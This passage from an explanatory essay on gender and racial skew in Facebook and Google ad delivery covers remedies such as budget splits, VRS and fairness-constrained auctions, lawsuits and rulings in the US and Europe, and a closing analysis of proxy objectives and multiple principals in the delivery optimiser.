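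Custom audiences built from voter records worked much better. In Durham, African American voters cast 69% of the votes from the campaign aimed at them. In Greensboro, however, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the campaign for African American voters and the one for all other voters. With a sixfold difference, an advertiser who wanted equal numbers of votes from two groups would have to spend six-sevenths of the money on the more expensive one.

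Balancing one trait can also leave another unbalanced. Women made up 55% of Greensboro's list of voters who were not African American, but cast 86% of the votes that came from it. An advertiser could run a separate campaign for every combination of race, age and gender, but small campaigns are expensive. When Gelauff and colleagues randomly divided one voter list into four parts, each with a quarter of the daily budget, the average cost per click rose. It fell back when they returned to the full list, so the rise was not simply due to people tiring of the ad.

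They therefore designed an algorithm that sorts the groups into a few campaigns and sets the budgets. In a simulation with Greensboro data, four campaigns gave 11 of 12 groups their full share of the votes, at about $34 per vote. When the target was lowered to 70% of a full share, all 12 groups met it, at about $25 per vote. The simulation assumed that Facebook would divide each campaign's money among the groups on its list according to their size, which was only roughly true in the real campaigns.

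### Four $5 campaigns against VRS

Imana and colleagues compared a budget split with Meta's VRS in their 2025 evaluation. In each of 36 comparisons, they divided $20 equally among campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and spent another $20 on a single campaign under VRS for a combined audience. They used the same six ads as in their other tests.

In the great majority of comparisons, the four small campaigns together reached more people than VRS did. This was true for Black, white, male and female users, so the split did not help one group at another's expense. Splitting the campaign also cost less per person reached.

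This result need not conflict with the higher cost of small campaigns in Greensboro, because Imana and colleagues compared the split with VRS, which raised the cost per person by about 12%, rather than with an ordinary campaign. They show that Meta's method costs more than it needs to, but not that a budget split adds no cost.

### A state agency on Google Search

Corpus and Koenecke tested a budget split in the state agency's campaign for people starting a business. Women owned only 39% of American businesses in 2023, and the agency worried that its ads would widen the gap. A marketing company ran two versions of the campaign on Google Search from April to November 2024, with the same ads, search terms and average daily budget of $65. One version was optimised for clicks and the other for conversions, which meant a second click on a useful link within the agency's site.

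The audience for the clicks version skewed male throughout the 31 weeks, while the audience for the conversions version fluctuated but skewed slightly female overall. Men who saw the clicks version were more likely than women to click on it, and women who saw the conversions version were marginally more likely than men to make the second click. The agency's choice between two reasonable objectives may therefore have affected who saw its ads, though Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause.

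A simple split into a men's and a women's campaign would have excluded everyone whose gender Google does not know. The agency wanted to reach these people too, but Google does not let advertisers target them separately. It does let an advertiser target them together with men or with women. Corpus and Koenecke used this option to build four campaigns, which they ran in two alternating pairs:

- The first pair targeted women in one campaign, and men plus people of unknown gender in the other.
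- The second pair targeted men in one campaign, and women plus people of unknown gender in the other.

They switched between the pairs by day and time for six weeks in January and February 2025, so that the campaigns would compete less with each other. In both the clicks and the conversions versions, they split the money equally between the campaigns for men and those for women.

| Google's goal | Who each campaign targeted | Male share of impressions with a gender label (99% range) |
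|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Everyone (2024) | 55.0% (54.8% to 55.4%) |
| Clicks | One gender plus unknown | 54.7% (53.3% to 56.1%) |
| Clicks | One gender only | 52.2% (51.0% to 53.4%) |
| Conversions | Everyone (2024) | 48.6% (48.0% to 49.1%) |
| Conversions | One gender plus unknown | 49.4% (47.8% to 51.1%) |
| Conversions | One gender only | 52.6% (50.8% to 54.3%) |

In the clicks version, the single-gender campaigns removed about half of the skew. The campaigns that included people of unknown gender changed it by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that, at the original campaign's scale, the single-gender campaigns would have shown the ad to over 4,000 more women, and those with unknown users to about 400 more. In the conversions version, the single-gender campaigns overcorrected and produced a male skew, while those with unknown users came close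 to an even balance.

Corpus and Koenecke describe including unknown users as a useful middle ground. The evidence for this is stronger on cost than on skew. Impressions were cheapest when the agency targeted everyone and most expensive when it targeted one gender, with the mixed campaigns in between. The comparison with 2024 is also less reliable than one between paired ads, because the split ran in different months, and rivals' bids and people's searches may have changed between them.

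The single-gender campaigns also show why an advertiser has to keep adjusting the budgets. In the clicks version, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that an impression cost about 10% more for women. At those prices, the agency would have needed to spend roughly 52% of the money on women to get equal numbers. It could not have worked this out from the 2024 results, because men were about 5% more expensive in the original campaign, where they accounted for 56.3% of the spending and 55.0% of the impressions. Prices measured before a campaign is split by gender can therefore lead an advertiser to give the larger budget to the wrong gender.

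The skew was slow to find because the marketing company held the campaign data and released it only on request. The agency has since listed the data it will require from future contractors.

### Choosing what to equalise

The state agency had a simple target of equal numbers. GetCalFresh, the non-profit Californian service behind the food-benefits campaign mentioned earlier, had the harder task of balancing equity against efficiency. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) found in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* that when the ads were optimised for the most enrolments per dollar, disproportionately few Spanish speakers enrolled because they cost more to reach.

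With invented numbers, say that the service has $10,000, that an enrolment costs $10 in English and $20 in Spanish, and that 30% of eligible people speak Spanish. Three defensible goals lead to different results:

| Goal | English-speaking enrolments | Spanish-speaking enrolments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many enrolments as possible | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Spending in proportion to eligible people | 700 | 150 | 850 |
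| Enrolments in proportion to eligible people | 538 | 231 | 769 |

Equal spending treats Spanish speakers as equally deserving of the service's money, but leaves them under-represented among those who get help. Proportional enrolment fixes that, but enrols 231 fewer families than the maximum. An optimiser can work towards any of these goals once someone has chosen one.

Koenecke and colleagues surveyed 1,532 Americans about the trade-off. Respondents generally preferred to accept fewer total enrolments so that more Spanish speakers could enrol. This is good evidence that the public does not want such a service to maximise enrolments alone, but it does not establish how many enrolments an advertiser should give up.

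### When the rules forbid the correction

The agency could split its campaign by gender only because advice for small businesses falls outside the restricted categories of housing, jobs and credit. The US ban on demographic targeting in those categories stops employers from excluding women, but also from buying a second campaign for women when their ad has reached mostly men. Advertisers therefore cannot make this correction in the areas where a skew is most likely to matter.

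The platform could make the split instead. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta already estimates users' race for VRS and has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically. Meta could combine these estimates and tools without letting advertisers choose or exclude any group. This would also help advertisers who don't know their audience's make-up or would struggle to manage a separate campaign for every combination of traits.

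Some platform rules make skew harder to correct even outside the restricted categories. Google gives free advertising to non-profit organisations but limits their bids to $2 a click. Corpus and Koenecke want Google to remove the limit because it can shut these organisations out of auctions for groups that cost more to reach.

### Guaranteeing each group a share

A more fundamental repair would change the auction. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, design an auction that earns the platform as much as possible while keeping each group's share of an ad's audience within set limits. Write q(*i*, *j*) for the probability that the next ad slot belongs to someone in group *j* and that ad *i* wins it. The auction must then satisfy

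**ℓ(*i*, *j*) ≤ q(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σₜ q(*i*, *t*) ≤ u(*i*, *j*)**

The sum runs over all groups, so the fraction in the middle is group *j*'s share of the ad's audience. Setting ℓ to 45% and u to 55% for both men and women would keep a job ad's audience close to balanced. The platform can set different limits for each advertiser, so a dress shop could still advertise mainly to women.

Celis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about bids, the platform can run the best auction of this kind just by adding a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each ad's score for each group. The ad with the highest adjusted score wins. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid, converted into the revenue the platform can expect from it.

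In the auction used earlier, stronger rivals for women meant that an ad with a score of 3 cents won 75% of men's auctions and 50% of women's. The platform could raise the ad's score for women to 4.5 cents, so that it wins 75% of both, or lower its score for men to 2 cents, so that it wins 50% of both. The total score of the winning ads falls least if the platform does some of each. If it adds 0.6 cents for women and subtracts 0.6 cents for men, the ad wins 60% of both, and the total falls by only about 1%.

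Out of 1,000 auctions for each group, women would see the ad 100 more times and men 150 fewer. The cheapest way to equalise shares therefore involves some levelling down, which a limit on shares does not prevent.

Celis and colleagues estimated the cost using records of about 20 million bids for Yahoo search ads from 2002 and 2003. The records do not contain users' gender, so the researchers used the two terms in each pair of related search terms to represent two groups of people. They selected 3,282 pairs with unbalanced results and required each advertiser to win equally often on both terms. On average, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and the number of auctions each advertiser won changed little.

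The loss is small partly because an auction can turn a tiny difference in bids into a large skew. If one advertiser bids $1.01 for men and $0.99 for women, and a rival bids $1 for either, the first advertiser reaches only men. Giving each advertiser half of the men and half of the women costs the platform no more than about 1% of its revenue. The loss would be larger if the bids differed more.

The 5% figure is a rough guide at best because it is based on search terms rather than people, uses bids more than 20 years old, and comes from a model that ignores campaigns starting and finishing at different times. Unlike with VRS, the platform would also have to know each viewer's group when it ran the auction. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, propose auctions based on individual fairness instead of group shares. These auctions do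 not require the platform to know the details of the fairness standard, and they perform close to the best possible within a class of fair auctions.

### Bidding for balance

An advertiser could also change its own bids without any change to the auction. In *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, Nasr and Tschantz (2019) work out how an advertiser should bid to get the most value from its campaign while ensuring that, after every auction, the numbers of impressions won for men and for women differ by no more than a fixed amount, K.

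In one of their examples, restated here in cents, the advertiser values every impression at 20 cents, and K is 1. Rivals bid about 21 cents for women and 5 cents for men. A woman arrives, followed by two men. If the advertiser bids 20 cents each time, it loses the auction for the woman and wins the first man for 5 cents, a gain of 15 cents. It then cannot bid on the second man. If it bids 22 cents for the woman instead, it pays 21 and loses a cent, but it can then win both men and gain 29 cents in total. Bidding more than an impression is worth can therefore be sensible, because it lets the advertiser keep buying. Bidding less can also be sensible. An advertiser who expects two men in a row, and can take only one, should bid low for the first in the hope of a bargain.

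Nasr and Tschantz tested their strategy on simulated bids and on the same Yahoo bids, to which they added viewers' genders at random. In a market like the one above, it gave the advertiser more value than bidding 20 cents every time. Balance cost the advertiser more when women were scarce, because rivals took most of the slots for women and the advertiser then had to stop buying slots for men. The company running the auction kept at least 99.3% of its revenue, and in most cases its revenue did not fall, because the balanced advertiser often bid more.

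The strategy requires the advertiser to know each viewer's gender before bidding. Some ad exchanges, which sell slots on many websites, give advertisers enough data to infer it, which puts viewers' privacy at risk. Meta places advertisers' bids for them, so an employer advertising there could use the strategy only if Meta offered it as a feature.

### Who pays for each repair

| Repair | Who must act | Who mainly pays | Evidence on cost |
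|---|---|---|---|
| VRS | Platform | Advertiser | About 12% more per person reached in Imana and colleagues' test ads |
| Budget split | Advertiser, or the platform for it | Advertiser | More per impression than an ordinary campaign on Google, but less per person than VRS on Meta |
| Balanced bidding | Advertiser, or a service that bids for it | Advertiser | Varies with prices and the number of women available; auction revenue at least 99.3% of normal in simulations |
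| Limits on shares in the auction | Platform | Platform | Less than 5% of revenue in simulations with Yahoo bids |

Nasr and Tschantz think platforms are more likely to accept balanced bidding than a new auction, because only the advertisers who opt in have to pay. But an employer who pays for balance gets fewer impressions for its money than a competitor who accepts the skew, so the employers who care least about a balanced audience are unlikely to opt in. A platform could avoid this by limiting the skew in the audience of every job ad.

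Gelauff and colleagues give reasons not to leave all repairs to the platform. Some advertisers don't want balance if it lowers their returns, and a platform may be unable to measure the outcome that matters, such as who voted. A tool for reaching particular groups can also help an advertiser exclude them.

Even when the advertiser pays, users also lose out, because a fixed budget then reaches fewer people, so fewer hear about a vacancy from a job ad. Imana and colleagues cite simulations by Baumann and colleagues in which fairness requirements led to levelling down unless the platform shared the cost.

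## Deciding who is legally responsible

A platform or an employer may choose to pay for a balanced audience, but neither has to unless it is legally responsible for the skew. Discrimination law is easiest to apply when one person made a choice, such as a landlord turning a family away. A job ad with a skewed audience is a harder case because the employer asked to reach everyone, the platform did not write the ad, and possibly nobody at either company wanted fewer women to see it.

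No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a platform's ad delivery broke the law. The main disputes have reached very different stages:

| Dispute | Ads | Outcome so far | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Meta | Housing | Settlement, with Meta denying wrongdoing | Four-year term ended in June 2026 |
| Liapes v. Facebook, California | Insurance | Appeal court let the allegations proceed | Returned to the trial court in 2023 |
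| Real Women in Trucking v. Meta | Jobs | Allegations made to a federal agency | Charge filed in December 2022 |
| Equal Rights Center v. Meta, District of Columbia | Education | Trial judge let the allegations proceed | Ongoing in September 2025 |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Jobs | Finding of discrimination, not legally binding | Ruling of February 2025 |
| French Défenseur des droits | Jobs | Finding of discrimination, with recommendations | Ruling of October 2025 |

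### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. *Discrimination at work*, a guide from the French government's Service-Public, describes indirect discrimination as a decision that "appears neutral" but leaves some people worse off than others.

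Suppose a warehouse advertises jobs on Facebook to all adults in a city and chooses link clicks as its goal. The ad reaches 900 of the 10,000 eligible men and 300 of the 10,000 eligible women.

The warehouse has not treated women differently. It may notice the imbalance in Meta's reports and leave the ad running, but knowing about a result is different from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a constitutional case from 1979, the US Supreme Court required proof that a decision-maker had acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

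Whether Facebook has treated women differently depends on how its software works. If gender is an input, and a woman gets a lower predicted click rate than a man with the same record, her sex has changed how Facebook treats her. Good motives would be a weak defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that an openly sex-based policy is disparate treatment even without ill will. If the software uses only data on which pages people follow, a claim of disparate treatment is much harder to make.

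A disparate-impact claim would start from the rates. The ad reached 9% of the men and 3% of the women. Under US employment law, the claim then has three steps:

1. The claimant ties the gap to a particular practice.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

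Disparate-impact claims follow similar steps in housing and employment law. The claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. Paired ads help here because they separate the effects of the platform's choices from those of market conditions. At the third step, where the claimant must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, they could point to Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) or to splitting the ad budget between demographic groups, but an employer can't adopt either without Meta.

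### Do the US statutes cover platforms?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, applies to employers, unions and employment agencies. An employment agency is anyone who regularly undertakes to find workers for employers or jobs for workers. A platform can argue that it is not an employment agency because it only sells advertising space. In *Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Co.* (1970), a federal court held that a newspaper was not an employment agency even though it printed separate job columns for men and women.

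The argument for holding Facebook responsible is that it chooses which individuals see each job ad, much as a recruiter does, whereas a newspaper gives every reader the same page. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an association of female drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. It alleged a pattern of gender and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook. The EEOC does not appear to have announced an outcome.

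The Fair Housing Act is easier to apply to a platform because its main prohibitions are not limited to landlords. It forbids making housing unavailable because of race, sex or other protected characteristics, and publishing housing ads that indicate a preference based on them. The advertising rule is hard to apply to skewed delivery because the ad itself may be neutral. In a 2022 complaint, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta settled, so no court ruled on whether the Act covers delivery.

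### Qualifications and interest as defences

In rare cases, Title VII lets an employer hire by sex if sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning it is reasonably necessary to the normal running of the business. The exception never applies to race. Warehouse work would not qualify merely because most warehouse workers are men.

In a disparate-impact case, the employer has to defend the practice that caused the gap. If the job involves heavy lifting, the warehouse might be able to justify a strength test that more men than women pass. It would have more trouble justifying a prediction of who will click on an ad, because the prediction doesn't measure whether someone can lift. The Domino's and Instacart comparison weakens the defence further, since Facebook delivered ads for much the same work to different mixes of men and women.

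US courts have sometimes accepted a difference in interest as an explanation for a disparity between groups. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court agreed with Sears that women had been less interested than men in its commission sales jobs. Sears had evidence of this from its managers and from surveys. A platform that relies only on clicks has a weaker case, because its own software determined who had the chance to click.

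### Section 230 and the platform's own choices

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim generally has to sue the user. A company loses this protection for content that it helped to create or develop.

Meta's best argument is that deciding who sees an ad is part of publishing it. The advertiser wrote the ad, and without it there would be nothing to deliver. Claimants reply that they object to the platform's own selection of the audience, not to the ad.

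Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' algorithmic recommendations, in cases that did not involve discrimination. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit treated matching content to users as part of publishing and therefore as protected. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated a recommendation as the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

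### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued the company in 2020, alleging that she had missed insurance ads because of her age or gender. Some of the advertisers had set age or gender limits, including one life insurer whose ad went only to men aged 30 to 49. She also alleged that Facebook's ad delivery software relied heavily on age and gender even when an advertiser had set no such limits.

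The trial court dismissed the case. It considered Facebook's tools neutral and held that Section 230 protected them. In the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), three judges reversed that decision. (The opinion carries a 2022 date by mistake; ACLU's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* page lists it under 21 September 2023.)

Liapes sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally prohibits only intentional discrimination. The judges held that she had alleged intentional discrimination, because software that uses age and gender to choose an audience is not neutral on its face. They rejected Facebook's commercial purpose as an excuse. A business may give a discount to anyone who brings a coupon, since any customer could do that, but it may not give a discount only to women.

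The court had to assume that Liapes's allegations were true. Her complaint cited one study that found a gender skew despite neutral targeting, and another, of more than 100,000 ads, that found credit ads tended to reach more men. The judges held that such evidence could support a claim of intent, although a skew alone would not be enough.

On Section 230, the court compared Facebook to a flatmate-finding website that had required users to state their sex and then used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Facebook likewise required users to give their age and gender and used both to choose audiences. The court thought this made Facebook partly a developer of the content. That reasoning is somewhat strained when applied to delivery, because the optimiser does not change the ad's wording.

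The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, urged California's Supreme Court to review the decision. In its letter (ICLE, 2023), the centre argued that with so many advertisers, users and auctions, some correlation between ad delivery and protected characteristics is inevitable. If every correlation could support a lawsuit, platforms and advertisers would face something close to strict liability (liability without fault).

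That is a serious objection to treating every skew as unlawful, but *Liapes* does not go that far. The claim survived because Liapes alleged that the software used age and gender directly. A tool like Special Ad Audiences, which ignored gender and still selected mostly men from a male list, might therefore escape the Unruh Act altogether.

Goldman, in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objects that the court treated publishing an ad like selling a product in a shop. He also points out that life insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. The insurance point could matter at trial, because California law allows some distinctions by age when a strong public policy supports them. Facebook did not make that argument on appeal.

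The court also let Liapes claim that Facebook had helped insurers to discriminate. This theory is of little use when only the platform's ad delivery discriminates, because an employer who asked for a balanced audience has done nothing wrong for the platform to assist. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and there appears to have been no finding on the facts since.

### College ads in the District of Columbia

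The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) is a cleaner test of delivery because it doesn't accuse any advertiser. The civil rights group alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Imana and colleagues measured this pattern in their audit of education ads.

The group sued under the District's consumer protection law. It alleged that Meta broke the District's Human Rights Act while dealing with consumers, and that Meta misled Black users by telling them it chose ads for their relevance and value without disclosing that race played a part. The consumer law does not require proof that anyone was misled, and the parts at issue do not require intent to mislead. Meta could perhaps answer the claim of misleading users by changing what it tells them, but that would leave the skew in place.

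On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let both claims against Meta proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Meta had argued that the case fell under a narrower rule against ads that announce a refusal to serve someone. Williams disagreed because nobody had alleged that the college ads contained such a message. She instead applied the general right to equal enjoyment of a service, and treated the delivery of personalised ads as the service.

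Meta also argued that the group had alleged neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams held that the group needed only to identify a practice (the delivery algorithm) and connect it to a disparity in who saw the ads. She did not discuss whether Meta could justify the disparity, so the interest defence remains available.

Her reasoning on Section 230 was simpler than California's. The alleged harm came from how the ads were steered, not from their content, so the claim did not seek to hold Meta liable for other people's content, even though there would have been no harm without the ads. This reasoning suits delivery cases better because it does not require a court to call the platform an author of the ad.

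Williams also had to accept the allegations as true. Meta objected that the complaint did not state how many Black users in the District had received the ads. The published audit would not supply that number, because its test audiences were voters in North Carolina. Williams told Meta to file its answer by 14 August 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in September 2025, and no later ruling appears to be public.

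### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

Unlike the American courts, European equality bodies have found discrimination. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint by the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness, whose test ads for mechanics' jobs had reached mostly men and those for preschool teaching jobs mostly women.

Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarises the ruling in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, which avoided the question in American law of whether Facebook is an employment agency. It held that the test results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta's Irish company had to rebut.

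According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta accepted that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. The Institute concluded that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

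The shifted burden of proof matters because Global Witness's tests could not rule out other explanations, such as a higher price for reaching women. Under the Dutch approach, Meta has to produce the evidence for those explanations.

The complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that the Institute had found no age discrimination, although some age groups had seen the ads more than others (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, October 2026). Meta had disputed that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over it. The Institute's rulings are not binding, so Meta faced no fine or enforceable order. Dotto reports that the Institute nevertheless expected Meta to revise the algorithm. No court appears to have reviewed the decision since.

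France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, it found that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently by gender and called this indirect discrimination. The complaint relied on test ads that Global Witness ran in France. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report back. Meta rejected the ruling, and there appears to be no public record of what it reported.

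The French and Dutch bodies both classed this kind of conduct as indirect discrimination, while the California court, based on Liapes's allegations, was willing to call it intentional. In each case, the software was said to use gender as part of its data. The label matters less in Europe, where either kind of discrimination can be unlawful, than under the Unruh Act, where a claim based on impact alone fails.

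### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September 2025, news organisations reported that the EEOC had told its staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact. A job seeker whose charge the agency closes can still sue, but has to find a lawyer and gather evidence without the agency's help.

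Agencies have also started to remove their own disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its regulations for organisations that receive federal money, but this has little direct effect on commercial ad delivery. A January 2026 proposal from the Department of Housing and Urban Development is more relevant. It would remove the department's disparate-impact rules for housing and leave the question to the courts.

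Private claimants can still bring disparate-impact cases, because neither the order nor the agencies can repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate-impact claims. The federal government, however, is unlikely to bring another case like its 2022 suit against Meta while this policy lasts. Housing claims are less secure than employment claims because they depend on that 2015 ruling, a 5–4 decision that a later Court could overturn.

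### State law

State and local law has become more important as federal agencies have withdrawn. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* presents the District of Columbia's combination of civil rights and consumer law as a model for cases elsewhere. The model's usefulness depends on state law. The District's court accepted a disparate impact claim, but California's Unruh Act requires intent.

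Some newer rules address software directly but apply mainly to employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined automated-decision systems to include software that directs job ads to particular groups. Employers in either state therefore have a reason to check who sees their ads, even though the platform selects the audience.

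### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms across the EU, with extra duties for the largest ones. A letter from the Dutch economy ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering confirms that Facebook and Instagram are both in this group. The Act does not require men and women to see a job ad in equal numbers. It does require the largest platforms to do the following:

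- Assess at least once a year whether their systems, including advertising, create serious risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
- Tell users the main factors that determined why they saw an ad.
- Keep a public archive of ads.
- Give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks.

The Act also bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as race, religion or health. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data under the ban, so it would not stop an optimiser from using gender to deliver a job ad. Equal-treatment law, which the Dutch and French bodies relied on, has to cover that case.

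The European Commission leads enforcement of the Act's duties on systemic risk, but national courts can enforce other parts of it. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let users permanently choose a feed without profiling, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for failing to comply. An appeal hearing was set for 26 January 2026. The case concerned feeds, but the order was enforceable, unlike the Dutch Institute's ruling on job ads.

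## Whether the optimiser departed from every party's instructions

A court can hold a platform responsible for a skewed audience without deciding whether the delivery optimiser followed anyone's instructions. Deciding that requires comparing the skew with each party's stated intent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats such comparisons as involving several principals, the parties on whose behalf a system acts. It argues that an AI system has no values of its own and that value conflicts arise because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly.

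### What each party asked for

Take an employer that advertises warehouse jobs on Facebook and chooses link clicks as its goal.

| Party | What it asked for | Where the request appears |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Adults of all genders, and as many clicks as the budget will buy | Campaign settings |
| Employer with a diversity policy | Applicants from every group | A document that the optimiser never receives |
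| Meta's managers | Ads that interest users, and advertisers who don't discriminate | Public documentation and policies |
| Meta's engineers | Accurate predictions of who will respond | Only implied, by the auction formula |
| Users | Usually nothing about job ads | Clicks and other behaviour, from which Meta infers interests |
| US lawmakers | No discrimination in recruitment | Statutes that name employers and employment agencies, but not ad platforms |

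The optimiser maximises total value. The bid and the estimated action rate serve the employer's request for clicks. The quality term favours ads that users are likely to find appealing, which also suits Meta. None of the three terms depends on the make-up of the audience.

None of the parties in the table asked for an audience that was 90% male, like that of the 2019 lumber ads, but no instruction known to have reached the optimiser ruled one out. The "all genders" setting makes women eligible to see an ad without fixing their share of the audience. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy forbids advertisers to exclude groups wrongfully, so it applies to advertisers' choices.

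This changed for housing ads when Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) announced. While VRS was in force, a large skew in a housing ad departed from what Meta's own managers had asked for. Job ads have no public target, so it is harder to say how much skew would count as a departure.

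Therefore, no party asked for the 2019 skew, but the optimiser did not break every party's instructions. There are three main explanations for how this could happen.

### An objective that left something out

One explanation is that the optimiser pursued a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks that stands in for what someone wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes of the world that affect the person's welfare. The robot optimises that objective indefinitely. More of each attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another.

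One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (R), the quality of engagement (Q), the diversity of content (D) and the well-being of the community (W). The value of the service to them is

**R + Q + D + W, where R² + Q² + D² + W² ≤ 100**

The limit represents users' finite attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, and diversity takes a lot of resources to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

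With invented starting values of 1 for R and Q and 7 for D and W, the service is worth 16. As the software raises R and Q together at the expense of D and W, the value climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when R and Q reach 7.1 and D and W reach zero. The software's own score, R + Q, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that the person's welfare can drop below any given level if trade-offs between attributes eventually stop being worthwhile and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This second result holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses.

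Ad delivery meets some of these assumptions. Without VRS, the auction score omits the make-up of the audience, which some employers care about. When groups differ in how much they cost to reach or how often they respond, an employer with a fixed budget usually has to give up some clicks to get a balanced audience. Baumann calls a similar gap, between what machine-learning systems optimise and what society expects of them, a "fundamental misalignment".

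But other assumptions fail. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the attributes in the objective, whereas withholding a job ad from a woman who would have clicked on it loses a click. In the earlier example, where 48 men and 10 women would click, the audience that produces the most clicks for the fewest impressions is still 17% female, while the model would predict zero. The harm is also limited, because the worst possible skew is an audience of one gender. And the model includes only one person to satisfy, while ad delivery involves both an employer and the platform company, which may value balance differently.

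The theorem about unlimited harm therefore does not apply to a job ad, but the weaker lesson still holds: more clicks are not evidence that an employer who also wants balance is better off.

The model's remedies are more useful here. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the software improves the others. Another is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. At the start of the content example, a little of the limited resource adds seven times as much value when put into revenue or engagement as into diversity or well-being, so the designers are right to optimise the first two. Once all four equal 5, they matter equally, and the designers should change the objective or stop optimising.

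This second remedy works only if the software worsens omitted attributes only when this improves the included ones, and does so slowly enough for people to react. Neither condition is safe to assume in ad delivery. An employer can see the gender split in Meta's reports but not the racial split. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the skew was present from the start of delivery, so an employer who checks a one-day campaign the next morning is too late to correct it.

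*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the model among works on another remedy, which is to limit how powerfully a system optimises a flawed objective. Burtch and colleagues found smaller audience differences in awareness campaigns, which fits this idea because these campaigns depend less on predicting what people will do.

### An employer who asked for clicks

The opposing explanation is that the software worked correctly, because the employer chose clicks and got them. Facebook told advertisers in its documentation that it would show an ad to the people in the target audience who were likely to produce the chosen result. The employer could have chosen reach instead, or checked the gender split while the ad was running and stopped the campaign.

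On this account, the conflict is between two things the employer wanted, clicks and balance, and it put only clicks into the settings. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes conveying goals to an agent from the agent's pursuit of them, and stresses that successful delegation also requires giving the agent discretion. An employer that delegates the choice of viewers and conveys only a wish for clicks has little ground to complain that the software used its discretion to find people likely to click.

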